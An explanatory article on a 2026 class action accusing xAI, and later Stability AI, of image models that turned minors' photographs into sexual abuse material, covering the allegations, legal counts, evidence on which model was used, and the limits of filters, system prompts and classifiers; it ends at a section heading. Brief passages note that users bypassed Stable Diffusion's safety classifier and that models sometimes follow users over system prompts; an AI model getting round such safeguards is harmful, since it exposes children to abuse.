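# The Tennessee teenagers' class action against xAI over AI-generated sexual images of minors

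## The plaintiffs, the images and the lawsuit

*Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.* is a proposed class action in the federal court in San Jose, California. Three plaintiffs from Tennessee, two of them still minors, filed it on 16 March 2026 against xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence (AI) company, which makes the chatbot Grok and the image and video generator Grok Imagine. (xAI merged into Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and has called itself SpaceXAI since July.) The plaintiffs allege that someone one of them knew used xAI's technology, through an app on his phone, to turn ordinary photographs of them into child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and then traded it online. CSAM, which federal statutes call child pornography, means images or video of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. Huo (2026), in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, described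 the suit as the first against xAI by underage people depicted in such images.

The plaintiffs' lawyers filed an amended complaint on 7 July 2026, according to MLex's *Teens file amended US claims alleging Grok made sexual images of them* (2026). It added two plaintiffs from other states, Jane Does 4 and 5, and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the lawyers now also allege that the app on the phone relied on Stability AI's tools, so it is uncertain which company's model made the Tennessee images.

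### From the first message to the arrest

Nearly everything publicly known about the events comes from the plaintiffs' filing, the *Class Action Complaint* (2026). Around 6 December 2025, someone messaged Jane Doe 1 from an anonymous Instagram account. The sender told her that a person she knew had generated pictures of her and uploaded them to the group-chat platform Discord, along with files depicting other girls. The sender had decided to warn her after seeing how explicit the files were.

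The sender then passed on some of the files. At least five of them, four images and a video, showed Jane Doe 1 nude, with her face visible, in places she recognised. Nothing in them looked fake to her, and she knew they were fabricated only because the scenes had never happened.

She then received a link to the Discord server, where she found images and videos of at least 18 other girls, many of whom she recognised from her school. The girls' real first names and the name of the school appeared to accompany the files. Accounts differ on how many of the 18 had their pictures altered. Huo wrote that the perpetrator had made sexually explicit material of all 18. The Washington Post's *Teens allege Musk's Grok chatbot made sexual images of them as minors* (2026) reports more cautiously that he had compiled images of more than 18 girls and altered some of them with AI. The lawyers' wording is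 consistent with both accounts.

Jane Doe 1 began alerting the other girls and their families. Local police opened a criminal investigation, and in late December 2025 they arrested the person she knew and searched his phone. Around 12 February 2026, about a month before the lawsuit, Jane Does 2 and 3 learned through the investigation that he had also used at least two of Jane Doe 2's photographs and at least one of Jane Doe 3's.

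The lawyers' account of the criminal case ends with the arrest and the search. Neither Huo nor The Washington Post reported charges, a plea or a conviction in March 2026, and Michigan Public reported none against the suspect in July. The lawyers call him the "perpetrator" throughout, but no reported court finding supports that description.

### How the photographs became source material

He allegedly started from ordinary photographs of the plaintiffs. One showed Jane Doe 1 at her school's homecoming in September 2025, and another was her yearbook photograph. The video was based on a picture she had taken with her family in 2024. During the criminal investigation, she learned of a further image, based on a photograph of her hiking. After the police spoke to Jane Doe 2, she looked through her Instagram account and found a series of beach photographs from October 2025 that matched their description.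 The lawyers do not identify the photograph used for Jane Doe 3's image.

The plaintiffs allege that he had a close and friendly relationship with Jane Doe 1 and exploited her trust to get her to send him photographs. He got others from social media.

Jane Doe 1 is now an adult, but that does not exclude her images from the federal statute. The *Class Action Complaint* quotes the statute's definition of "identifiable minor", which covers a recognisable person who was a minor when the picture was altered, or whose image *as a minor* was used to make it. Jane Doe 1 knows that at least three of the photographs date from before she turned 18.

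The filing is inconsistent about how many of her files are CSAM. The lawyers count four images and a video in one paragraph, and three images and a video a little later. They also say that all of the files were made between 28 July and 6 December 2025. The second date is the day she saw them. The first is the day Grok Imagine was released, so they are assuming that xAI's model made the files. The photographs alone show much less. For instance, the image based on the homecoming picture cannot have been made before late September.

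The plaintiffs say that an image model "produced" these files. Such a model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the most common method, diffusion, engineers take a huge collection of captioned pictures, add random visual static to each one, and adjust the parameters until the model becomes good at estimating which part of its input is static. To generate a picture, the model starts from static and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the user's words, until a coherent picture is left.

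Altering an existing photograph takes one change to this procedure. *Getty Images v. StabilityAI* (2025), a pleading from the photo agency's suit against Stability AI, describes the company's image-to-image generation, in which the user supplies a picture as the prompt, alone or with text. In a typical diffusion system, the software then starts from the supplied photograph with some static added, rather than from static alone. Enough of the original remains to carry over a face, a posture or a background, and the model fills in the rest to suit the instruction.

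The model has no information about the body of the person in the photograph, so it generates one from patterns in its training pictures. The result can harm an actual child because the face is still real. Lawyers call such a picture a morphed image, meaning one of a real, identifiable minor that someone has altered to show the minor in sexually explicit conduct. The plaintiffs stress that the photographs were lawful until the model altered them, and that the user controls none of the steps after giving the prompt. They rely heavily on this description to argue that xAI itself made the images and did not merely supply a tool.

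xAI's own system may not use diffusion. Elsewhere, the *Class Action Complaint* quotes xAI's December 2024 announcement of a new image model, which xAI called "autoregressive". An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The lawyers do not say which method Grok Imagine used in the second half of 2025. The difference matters little for their purposes, because with either method the user provides a photograph and an instruction and the model computes the picture.

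Where the model runs matters more. Some developers run their models on their own servers, and other companies' software sends requests to them over a connection called an API. The plaintiffs allege that xAI does this, so that every image made with Grok passes through xAI's servers. Stability AI's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters, change them and run them on an ordinary computer. Michigan Public noted that the developer of such a model generally cannot see what users ask for.

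### The trading of the files and the harm the plaintiffs allege

Jane Doe 1 learned that the suspect had uploaded her files to Telegram, a messaging app, and Mega, a file-sharing service, as well as to Discord. According to the criminal investigator, he offered them in Telegram group chats with hundreds of other users and received sexually explicit material of other minors in return. Anyone who accepted such a trade could keep a copy and pass it on, so seizing his phone would not remove the copies he had already sent.

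Much of the injury the plaintiffs describe follows from this. Jane Doe 1 alleges anxiety, depression, trouble eating and sleeping, and recurring nightmares. She finds it hard to attend school and has had to ask for academic support and special accommodations. She also fears that the suspect may still be making images of her.

Jane Doe 2 says she sought medical help because she could not sleep. She avoids her school campus, dreads her graduation, and worries that college admissions officers will find the images and think they are real. She is the only one of the three who says she fears retribution for taking part in the criminal investigation. Jane Doe 3 describes constant stress and a fear that someone will see the image and recognise her face. She has no way of knowing how many people can access it. All three allege damage to their reputations because a viewer could not easily tell that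 the pictures were altered, and Jane Does 2 and 3 also say they fear stalking.

These allegations also matter legally because Masha's Law, the federal statute behind the first three claims in the suit, allows a victim to sue only if they suffered personal injury.

The plaintiffs also face a harm with no clear end. All three learned from law enforcement that digital identifiers for their files are now in a national database at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the non-profit organisation that receives companies' reports of suspected CSAM. Such identifiers are usually hashes, short strings of characters calculated from a file, which let investigators recognise a copy without viewing the image again. The plaintiffs expect NCMEC to notify them each time their files turn up in a criminal case or investigation. Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms representing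 them, has said publicly that the notices will come for the rest of their lives, while the *Class Action Complaint* says that they "will likely" come. The notices can cover only the copies that investigators find, and the plaintiffs describe undetected trading as perhaps even more distressing.

### The app on the phone

Many readers probably know this case as a story about the Grok chatbot. The Washington Post named Grok in its headline and reported near the top that, according to police, the arrested person had used it to edit photographs. Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk's xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* presented the suit as the latest challenge to Grok, and MLex's July summary also attributed the images to the chatbot.

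In March, the three Tennessee plaintiffs alleged that the suspect used a third-party app, meaning one made by another company that creates images with an AI developer's model. Huo said the suspect used neither the Grok chatbot nor X, the social network that xAI also owns. The lawyers have not named the app. The Washington Post also described apps that let people use Grok without visiting its website.

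The support for the allegation varies in strength. Police told Jane Doe 2's mother that the suspect had used xAI's tool, also known as Grok, through an app on his phone. The lawyers assert without qualification that this app relied on Grok's image and video tools. They allege "on information and belief" that the app's maker held a licence from xAI or had bought access in some other way, and that xAI's servers generated the material. The phrase means that a party believes something but cannot yet show it from direct knowledge. The lawyers also told The Washington Post that outside experts had helped them identify Grok as the source.

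The Tennessee images did not come from the wave of altered pictures that users made with Grok on X around New Year 2026. The two stories are easy to confuse because much of the *Class Action Complaint* concerns Grok's own products, covering both that wave and Spicy Mode, the Grok Imagine setting that xAI promoted for sexual content. According to the lawyers, the wave took off after a post by Musk on 31 December 2025. Jane Doe 1 had seen her files more than three weeks earlier, and the police made their arrest in late December. The events on X may still be evidence of how xAI designed its model and what it knew about the model.

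Because the suspect used another company's app, the plaintiffs have to show how a request typed into that app reached xAI's model, and what xAI knew about the app's customers. Jane Does 4 and 5, who joined the lawsuit in July, allege that the men in their cases used Grok itself.

### The case in court

The March filing set up the case as follows.

- Court: the United States District Court for the Northern District of California, San Jose Division, case number 5:26-cv-02246.
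- Plaintiffs: Jane Doe 1, and Jane Does 2 and 3, who as minors sue through their guardians. All three live in Tennessee.
- Defendants: X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary X.AI LLC, both Nevada companies. X.AI Corp. has its principal address in Palo Alto, California.
- Plaintiffs' lawyers: Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein, with Annika K. Martin as lead counsel, and Baehr-Jones Law, whose founder Vanessa Baehr-Jones used to prosecute child sex offences and human trafficking for the federal government.
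- Counts 1 to 3: production with intent to distribute, distribution, and possession of child pornography, all under Masha's Law (18 U.S.C. § 2255), which lets victims of listed child-exploitation crimes sue for actual damages or $150,000.
- Count 4: benefiting from a sex-trafficking venture, under the Trafficking Victims Protection Act.
- Count 5: commercial use of the plaintiffs' likenesses without consent, under California's right-of-publicity statute.
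- Count 6: unlawful and unfair business practices, under California's Unfair Competition Law.
- Counts 7 and 8: defective design of Grok, pleaded once as strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and once as negligence.
- Count 9: negligent undertaking, or carelessness in a protective task that xAI had taken on.
- Count 10: negligence per se, meaning negligence shown by the breach of a statute, here the duty to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC.
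- Counts 11 and 12: negligent and intentional infliction of emotional distress.
- Count 13: public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares.

A complaint opens a civil lawsuit. In it the plaintiffs give their version of the facts, name the laws they think the defendant broke, and ask for a remedy, in this case money and an order to stop the alleged conduct. The complaint proves nothing by itself. Defendants often respond by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then generally assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. Plaintiffs who survive that stage can gather evidence, but they have not yet proved their claims. Useful evidence in this case would include the contents of the suspect's phone, the records of the company behind the app, and any logs xAI kept. At a trial the plaintiffs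 would have to persuade a jury that their account is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that prosecutors need against the man police arrested.

xAI's side of the story was thin when the suit began. The company did not respond to Huo, and it did not respond to the Associated Press either, as Loller (2026), in *Three Tennessee teenagers are suing Elon Musk's xAI*, reported. Musk had written on X in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He added that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking" could make it act unexpectedly, in which case the company fixes the fault at once. That denial came two months before the suit and concerned Grok's own output. It leaves open what happened inside an app that another company built.

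The students are also seeking to represent others in a class action and to proceed under pseudonyms, Loller reported. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs represent a larger group with similar claims, so that one court can decide the common questions once. The students' lawyers estimate that the group includes at least thousands of people who had photographs of themselves as minors altered by xAI's model. To certify a class, a judge must find, among other things, that the group is too large for everyone to sue together, that its members' claims share questions of law or fact, and that the named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the rest. If the plaintiffs want damages for the whole group, they must also show that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones. Until a judge certifies the class, the suit does not bind other people whose photographs the model altered.

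## Which company's model made the images

The Tennessee plaintiffs' lawyers blamed Grok for the images in March 2026 and pointed to Stability AI's tools in July. It is unclear from reports of the amended complaint whether they still blame Grok as well. The plaintiffs will eventually need to show which model made the images, because a court is unlikely to make one company pay for what another company's model produced.

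### The March argument for Grok

The *Class Action Complaint* starts from something the police said and concludes that xAI's own servers made the files. It states some steps in that reasoning as fact and pleads others "on information and belief".

| Step in the argument | How the lawyers plead it | Support they give |
|---|---|---|
| Police told Jane Doe 2's mother that the suspect had used xAI's technology through an app on his phone | Fact | The conversation itself |
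| The app relied on Grok's image and video tools | Fact | Nothing beyond the police statement |
| xAI sells access to its image and video models to the makers of other apps | Information and belief | An xAI announcement of 28 January 2026, which named five customers |
| This app's maker had a licence from xAI or had bought access in some other way | Information and belief | Nothing specific to this app |
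| Grok runs on xAI's servers even when a request starts in another company's app | Information and belief | xAI's commercial interest in keeping its model from being copied |
| xAI's servers held the finished files and sent them to the suspect through the app | Information and belief | The earlier steps |

In the legal claims, the lawyers drop the qualification and write that xAI's technology produced the files and distributed them from its servers. Some press accounts dropped it too. Quartz's *Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI*, for example, reports the alleged routing through xAI's servers without indicating that the lawyers were partly guessing.

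Pleading this way is proper. Federal judges generally accept allegations on information and belief when the defendant holds the relevant facts, and only xAI and its customers would have the contracts and server records. But the argument depends on its first step, and the plaintiffs have little evidence for it.

The lawyers do not explain how the police knew which model the app used. Officers had searched the phone, so they may have found technical evidence, or they may have only read the app's name or its description in an app store. An app's maker can advertise a well-known model without using it. The lawyers' paraphrase also inspires little confidence, because it confuses the company with its model by describing the tool as "xAI, a generative AI also known as Grok".

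The statement also concerned only Jane Doe 2's images. The lawyers do not report that the police named a tool to Jane Doe 1 or to Jane Doe 3's family. In Jane Doe 3's case, the lawyers attribute the alteration to "the AI tools/Grok", which is vaguer than their wording for the others. It is reasonable to suspect that the man used the same app for everyone, but this is an inference.

The argument that the images were made on xAI's servers is much stronger. The lawyers argue that a company selling access to a private model has good reason to keep it on its own machines, since a customer with a copy could pass it on and destroy its value. They add that such models typically need large clusters of specialised chips. They go too far when they write that xAI has not made Grok publicly available, because xAI published the parameters of two older Grok language models in 2024 and 2025. But those models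 produce text, and xAI had not published the parameters of its image generator. So if Grok did make the Tennessee images, xAI's servers almost certainly did the computing.

### What xAI was selling before the arrest

The lawyers' main evidence that xAI sells its image models to other companies is its announcement of the Grok Imagine API on 28 January 2026. That was more than seven weeks after Jane Doe 1 saw her files and about a month after the arrest.

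The five customers xAI named were HeyGen, Fal, ComfyUI, Invideo and Flora. The lawyers describe all five as platforms "built off Grok", but they do not allege that the suspect used any of them. The description is also imprecise. ComfyUI, for example, is an open-source interface that people were already using to run Stable Diffusion in 2023. Because xAI could name these companies on the day of the announcement, they probably had access somewhat earlier, but it is unclear whether any had it by the autumn of 2025.

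xAI did sell image generation to developers before then. It first did so in March 2025, with a model called grok-2-image-1212, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk’s xAI expands developer tools with groundbreaking image generation API* (2025). Cyber Daily's *xAI adds new image generation capabilities in API* (2025) gives more detail. The model could return up to ten pictures per prompt, at seven US cents each, and customers could not adjust the quality, size or style. An app's maker could therefore have been paying xAI for pictures well before the suspect made the files, and the plaintiffs do not need the January announcement to show that such a business existed.

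This product does not seem able to do what the suspect allegedly did. Business Today described it as a tool for making images from text prompts. AI/ML API, which resold access to the model, called it xAI's flagship image generator as of summer 2025. AI/ML API's *Grok 2 Image* lists a text prompt, the number of pictures and the return format as inputs, with no field for uploading a photograph. A model that receives only words cannot copy a particular schoolgirl's face from her yearbook picture. The product also returned still pictures, whereas one of Jane Doe 1's files is a video.

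The plaintiffs' lawyers believe that the suspect altered Jane Doe 2's beach photograph between 12 October and late December 2025. Their claim therefore depends on another company's app having been able to send a photograph to xAI's model and get an altered one back during those weeks.

The app could have used Grok to edit photos if xAI had added photo editing for developers in the autumn, or had given some companies early or private access to Grok Imagine. It could also have relied on xAI's consumer product. In August 2025 Musk announced that X Premium subscribers could make images and videos with Grok Imagine in the Grok app, and another company's app could perhaps have passed its customers' requests through ordinary paid accounts. This would be consistent with the lawyers' allegation that the app's maker held a licence "or had otherwise purchased its access to Grok".

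If the app was quietly using consumer accounts, that would help the plaintiffs explain how Grok could have made the files without a suitable API. But xAI might then not have known that the app existed, which would weaken their lawyers' claim that xAI used it as a "cut-out" to profit deliberately from illegal images while shielding itself from liability. The use of consumer accounts also would not fit the lawyers' allegation that xAI's customers were often companies based abroad, which sold subscriptions to the people who made the images.

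None of this rules out Grok, since public product descriptions don't always cover everything a company sells, and the reseller may not have offered every feature. But the March filing contains no evidence that xAI was selling the necessary service when the images were made.

### The change of theory in July

In March, the lawyers wrote that the suspect's app "relied on Grok's image- and video-producing tools". In July, according to Michigan Public, they wrote that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". The two sentences are otherwise very similar, and both concern the images of "Plaintiffs" in general.

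The lawyers may have added the new sentence and kept the old one, in which case the Tennessee plaintiffs now accuse both companies over the images of themselves. Or the lawyers may have replaced the old sentence. Because an amended complaint takes the place of the original, the Tennessee plaintiffs would then have dropped their accusation that Grok made their images, and the case against xAI would depend on Jane Does 4 and 5. Reporters have quoted too little of the amended complaint to show which change the lawyers made.

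The lawyers' own publicity is the best evidence that they dropped the accusation that Grok made the Tennessee images. In March, Lieff Cabraser announced a suit for three victims whose images came from "xAI's Grok tool". When it announced the July filing, the firm attributed only Jane Doe 4's and Jane Doe 5's images to Grok. It described Stability AI's models as the basis for other companies' "nudify" apps, which fits the Tennessee allegations well.

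Other evidence suggests that they kept it. Michigan Public reported that the lawyers had updated the complaint "to add" the sentence about Stability AI. The July announcement also mentions a Tennessee subclass for each of the two proposed classes. A Tennessee subclass suing xAI would normally need a representative from Tennessee, and the two new plaintiffs live in Wyoming and Wisconsin, so one of the original three would be a natural choice.

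The remaining sources are less useful. MLex's July summary still attributed the images to Grok, but its wording closely follows the agency's earlier summary, *xAI sued by Tennessee teens who allege Grok made sexual images* (2026). It repeats the reference to a single perpetrator, although the new plaintiffs accuse two other men. The law firm Lieff Cabraser's own case page, *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation*, still described only the March theory in September 2026, probably because it was out of date.

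The plaintiffs could accuse both companies, because federal procedure lets them plead alternatives, even inconsistent ones, when they do not yet know which is true. Both accusations could also be correct, since some apps offer several models or switch between suppliers, and an app could use one model for still pictures and another for video. The March sentence also covered video, but the July sentence covers only "image-producing" tools. Stability AI has released video models too, but the July sentence does not account for Jane Doe 1's video.

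Reports of the July filing give no reason for the change. The plaintiffs' lawyers may have learned more about the app, which would be an ordinary reason to amend. But xAI's lawyers will probably ask what the outside experts behind the March accusation found, and whether those experts still believe it.

### Why it matters where the model ran

Suppose first that the app sent its requests to xAI. xAI's servers would have received the photograph and the instruction, run the model, and sent back the new picture. xAI would have had custody of that picture for at least a moment. It could have checked the instruction before running the model and the picture before releasing it. It could also have cut off a customer whose users kept asking for illegal images.

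Whether xAI had custody of the files matters most for the claims that xAI itself possessed and distributed them, and logs matter as evidence. The lawyers write that "in many implementations" the developer's systems save or log what the model generates. They are describing the industry in general, and do not claim to know what xAI recorded or how long it kept the records.

If the app's maker had downloaded one of Stability AI's open-weight models, it could have run the model on its own computers or on rented ones. Stability AI would not have received the photograph or the resulting image, so it could not have refused the request. It also could not have withdrawn the copy that the app's maker already had. It might not even have known who was using the model, whereas a company that buys access through an API usually has an account and a bill.

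The plaintiffs would then have to focus on Stability AI's choices before anyone downloaded the model, such as how to select the training pictures and whether to release the model. They would also lose a likely source of evidence, because the app's maker might have the only full record of what happened, and nobody has reported that it is a defendant.

The quoted July sentence is also consistent with a third arrangement, in which the app's maker paid to use a model on servers that Stability AI controlled. That would make Stability AI's position look much more like xAI's. But the lawyers' public statements focus on the open-weight models, so this does not seem to be their theory.

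### The allegations about Stable Diffusion

The plaintiffs mainly accuse Stability AI of training early versions of its model on data containing CSAM, and of later abandoning a safeguard because users disliked it.

The plaintiffs' first accusation is that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights despite knowing that its training data included CSAM, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. Researchers at Stanford University reported in 2023 that the underlying dataset came from an unguided crawl of the internet, which had collected a large amount of explicit material, including some CSAM.

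The Stanford finding is good evidence of what was in the data, but weaker evidence of what Stability AI knew when it released the model, because Stable Diffusion 2 was already out in November 2022 and version 1 came before that. To show that the company knew at the time of release, the plaintiffs would need earlier evidence, such as internal messages or warnings from outside. The finding is more useful against anything Stability AI released after 2023, when the company almost certainly knew about the problem.

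It is also uncertain how much the illegal pictures contributed to what the model can do. A model can learn what naked adults look like from legal pornography and what children look like from ordinary photographs, and combine the two. The plaintiffs' argument relies on this. CyberScoop quotes them saying that models capable of sexually explicit images "would foreseeably be used to generate CSAM" without suitable safeguards. If so, removing every illegal picture from the training data would not have been enough to prevent the model from being used this way.

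The second accusation depends on a difference between two kinds of safeguard. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with a classifier, a separate program meant to block explicit pictures. A classifier works reasonably well when the developer runs the whole system, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can choose whether to run the classifier with it. CyberScoop reported that other developers could make modified versions that bypassed the protection.

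For version 2, Stability AI changed the training data instead. It said it had filtered out sexual content to restrict the model's ability to generate CSAM, according to a November 2022 report in The Verge that Michigan Public cites. A model trained on few images of naked bodies is worse at generating them, and this limitation remains when someone downloads the model. People can undo it by training an open-weight model further on their own pictures, but that takes more effort than leaving out a separate program.

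Some users were angry, and one called the change "censorship". The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI removed the stronger restrictions from its next release because version 2 was unpopular, and that makers of nudify apps then built on the less restricted models. Annika Martin, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told Michigan Public that the company "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in" and chose profit instead.

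A study by researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other institutions gives this account some support. According to Michigan Public, the researchers found that people frequently used a more recent Stability AI model to generate sexual or other "not safe for work" content, which made up a larger share of that model's output than of version 2's. They also found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it.

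These findings are consistent with Stability AI having loosened its filter to win users back, but they do not establish that it did so. People who wanted sexual images would have avoided version 2, so the difference in output partly reflects who used each model. Version 2 may also have been unpopular for unrelated reasons, such as the quality of its pictures. The plaintiffs would need the company's internal records to show why it changed the filter.

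Even so, version 2 may be the plaintiffs' most useful evidence against Stability AI. The company had said that filtering the training data would restrict the model's ability to generate CSAM, and it released version 2 on that basis. That could weaken the argument, open to developers of open-weight models, that they have no control over what strangers do with a download.

No report identifies which version the app used, so it is unclear whether any of this caused the Tennessee images. If the app ran on a descendant of version 1, the alleged retreat after version 2 did not directly contribute to the images. If it ran on a later model, the Stanford finding may be irrelevant, unless Stability AI trained that model on the same data. Someone else may also have modified the model before the app used it, in which case Stability AI could blame the modification.

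Stability AI told Michigan Public that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong". It said it has "implemented robust safeguards" and works with civil society groups and other technology companies to strengthen them. It did not respond to CyberScoop. The published statement does not address the plaintiffs' main points about the app and the alleged retreat, or whether the safeguards would still work after someone had downloaded and altered a model.

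### What evidence would identify the model

The suspect's phone should show the name of the app, and it may also contain account details, payment receipts and the time the suspect saved each file. Those times could replace the lawyers' estimates.

But the phone may not reveal which model made the images, because apps of this kind typically send the photograph to the app company's server, which either runs a model itself or forwards the request to another company. The app company's records would be more informative. A contract with xAI, or invoices covering the right weeks, would strongly support the March theory, while a copy of a Stability AI model on the company's servers would support the July one. If the company offered both models, the plaintiffs would need its records of individual requests. Getting any of these records could be slow if the company is abroad, since American courts have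 limited power to make foreign businesses hand over documents.

xAI's logs could provide an independent check. Investigators could look for requests from the app's account at the times recorded on the phone, or compare any stored pictures with the hashes of the plaintiffs' files. An ordinary hash matches only an exact copy, so the comparison could fail if the app had resized or compressed the picture before delivering it. A search that found nothing would help xAI only if its logs were complete for the period.

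Marks inside the files are less likely to identify the model. Google's and OpenAI's image generators add digital watermarks that disclose a picture's AI origin, but xAI had not adopted such a standard by March 2026, Huo reported. The plaintiffs say that nothing labelled their images as AI-generated. One would expect that from Grok, but also from an app whose maker had downloaded a model and chosen not to add a mark.

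Experts could also compare the images with pictures from each model, looking for the faint statistical patterns that image generators tend to leave. Compression and later modification of a model can blur those patterns, so a result might point to one company's model without being conclusive. Possessing the files is a crime, so the lawyers cannot simply send copies to a laboratory, and law enforcement would probably have to control any examination.

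## Whether Grok was defectively designed

Showing that Grok made the images would not be enough for the plaintiffs to win. They would also have to show that xAI is legally responsible for them, and one of their main theories is that xAI designed Grok badly. The argument runs as follows:

- xAI chose to let Grok make sexual images.
- Nobody can stop a model that makes sexual images of adults from also making them of children.
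- Other AI companies already used safeguards against this.
- xAI left those safeguards out.
- The plaintiffs suffered their injuries as a result.

xAI can hardly dispute that it chose to allow sexual images, because it advertised the feature. Most of the argument depends on the claim about adults and children, which the lawyers overstate. But these plaintiffs may not need that claim. The suspect allegedly started from photographs of real people, and a rule against sexualising any such photograph would have protected the plaintiffs whatever their ages.

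### The safeguards and what they can miss

The March *Class Action Complaint* lists eleven measures as industry standard. Some, such as watermarks and takedown procedures, only help once an image exists. Others could have stopped Grok from making or delivering the image.

The earliest of these is to filter sexual pictures out of the training data, as Stability AI said it had done for Stable Diffusion 2. OpenAI and Google do this too, according to a separate *Class Action Complaint* that a South Carolina woman filed against xAI in January 2026. Filtering software will miss some pictures in a collection of billions. A bigger problem for xAI is that it was selling a model that could generate nudity, and thorough filtering would keep a model from learning what naked bodies look like.

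Developers can also red-team a model before release, which means hiring outside experts to try to get forbidden results and then fixing the weaknesses the experts find. Red-teaming only catches what the testers think of trying. It is also unusually difficult for CSAM, because making such an image is a crime even for a tester. Companies can instead test separately whether a model makes sexual images of adults and whether it makes realistic images of children, and treat a model that does both as dangerous.

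Once the model is in use, a prompt filter checks each request before the model runs. The simplest filters look for forbidden words, while better ones use a second model to judge what the user means. When someone uploads a photograph, the filter has to examine it as well as the words, because the same instruction could be lawful with a picture of a consenting adult and criminal with a yearbook photograph.

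A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer adds to every request. The plaintiffs' lawyers write that system prompts "override any user prompts". Developers intend this, but a model sometimes follows the user instead. Developers also use human ratings to train models to refuse certain requests, which makes refusal more likely but not certain. System prompts are quick and easy to change, but they offer little protection on their own.

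An output classifier checks the finished picture. To catch CSAM while allowing adult nudity, it has to detect whether the picture is sexual and whether the person is a minor. Detecting a minor is much harder, because software that estimates age from a face is commonly wrong by a few years. The Tennessee plaintiffs were high-school students, so an error of that size could classify them as adults. A classifier that blocks every sexual picture based on a real person's photograph doesn't have to estimate age.

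Hash matching would probably not have prevented these images. It compares files with a database of known CSAM, so it helps developers remove that material from their training data and block uploads of it. The plaintiffs' original photographs were lawful, and the altered versions were new, so neither would have been in the database.

Combining safeguards helps, but less than it would if their mistakes didn't overlap. If a prompt filter and an output classifier each missed one illegal request in 20, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 400 would get past both. In practice more would, because some requests are hard for both to catch. For example, an age check on the uploaded photograph and another on the finished picture could both misclassify a 17-year-old who looks 20 as an adult.

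The plaintiffs' lawyers write that xAI used none of the industry's standard methods, but they contradict this in their own filing, where they describe a system prompt that banned CSAM and acknowledge that Grok was supposed to refuse complete nudity on X. Lawyers in other cases have been more careful. In the January suit, they alleged that xAI did not "properly" implement prompt filtering on X. Oregon, which sued in November 2026, alleges that Grok lacked "adequate" testing and filtering (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). That version would be easier for the Tennessee plaintiffs to prove and would probably serve them just as well.

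### Could xAI have allowed adult images and prevented these?

The plaintiffs' lawyers write that a model capable of making sexual images of adults "cannot be prevented" from making CSAM, and that any system prompt against it will "inevitably fail". But in the design-defect claim itself, they say only that alternative designs "would reduce" the output of CSAM, and the evidence supports this weaker claim.

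The case against Stability AI also assumes that a model can combine things it learned separately, and there is good evidence for this. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on pictures of simple objects that differed in shape, colour and size, and found that the models could learn to draw combinations left out of the training data. Success depended on learning every property well. A model that gets each of three properties right 90% of the time, for instance, would get all three right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This helps explain why the ability to draw a combination can seem to appear suddenly as training continues.

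Colours and shapes are very different from photographs of people, but child-safety specialists worry about the same ability. Thorn, a non-profit organisation that develops technology against child sexual abuse, warned in its 2024 Safety by Design principles for generative AI that some models can combine adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children to produce CSAM. The lawyers cite Thorn as a source of industry standards. But Thorn also asks developers to address the risk of training on the two kinds of picture together. A developer could therefore reduce the risk without giving up adult content, for instance by training an adult-content model on no pictures of children.

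Keeping the two apart would have helped these plaintiffs less. The user of a photo editor supplies the child's face, so the model doesn't need to have learned what children look like. An older teenager's body also differs little from an adult's. The claim that prevention is impossible is therefore most persuasive for altered photographs of teenagers, if one ignores the filters around the model.

The claim is much weaker once the filters are included. The lawyers also cite NIST AI 100-4, a 2024 survey of technical methods by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, though they call it a standard. It describes data filtering, prompt and output filters, hashing and testing as ways to reduce the risk, each with limits. Nobody has proved that a company that allows adult nudity cannot block CSAM, or shown that it can block all of it. For example, a system that stopped 99.9% of a million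 illegal requests would still fulfill 1,000 of them.

A complete ban on sexual content has the same weakness, because developers also enforce it with imperfect filters. Its advantage is that the filter only has to detect sexual content, and when it fails, the person shown will often be an adult. That is a sensible reason to adopt a ban, but it does not justify the lawyers' claim that a ban is the "only way" to keep CSAM out.

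A narrower rule would fit this case better. xAI could have let users make sexual pictures of imaginary adults but refused to sexualise any photograph of a real person. Musk described a similar rule in a post on 14 January 2026, writing that Grok's adult setting should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" (reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, Popular AI, 2026). The plaintiffs can ask why xAI did not enforce that distinction six months earlier.

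xAI may have tried to. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) mentions that the original Grok Imagine app put some friction in the way of using real photographs. That suggests xAI had recognised the danger by August 2025. It is unclear how well the friction worked, or whether it applied to requests from other companies' apps.

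The plaintiffs' lawyers take a risk by insisting that a tool that makes sexual images of adults can't be prevented from making them of minors. If only a complete ban on sexual images would work, they are asking the court to treat as defective every tool that makes lawful sexual images of adults. xAI can also respond that no reasonable filter would have protected the plaintiffs. A narrower rule that doesn't require a complete ban avoids both problems.

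### Spicy Mode and the system prompt

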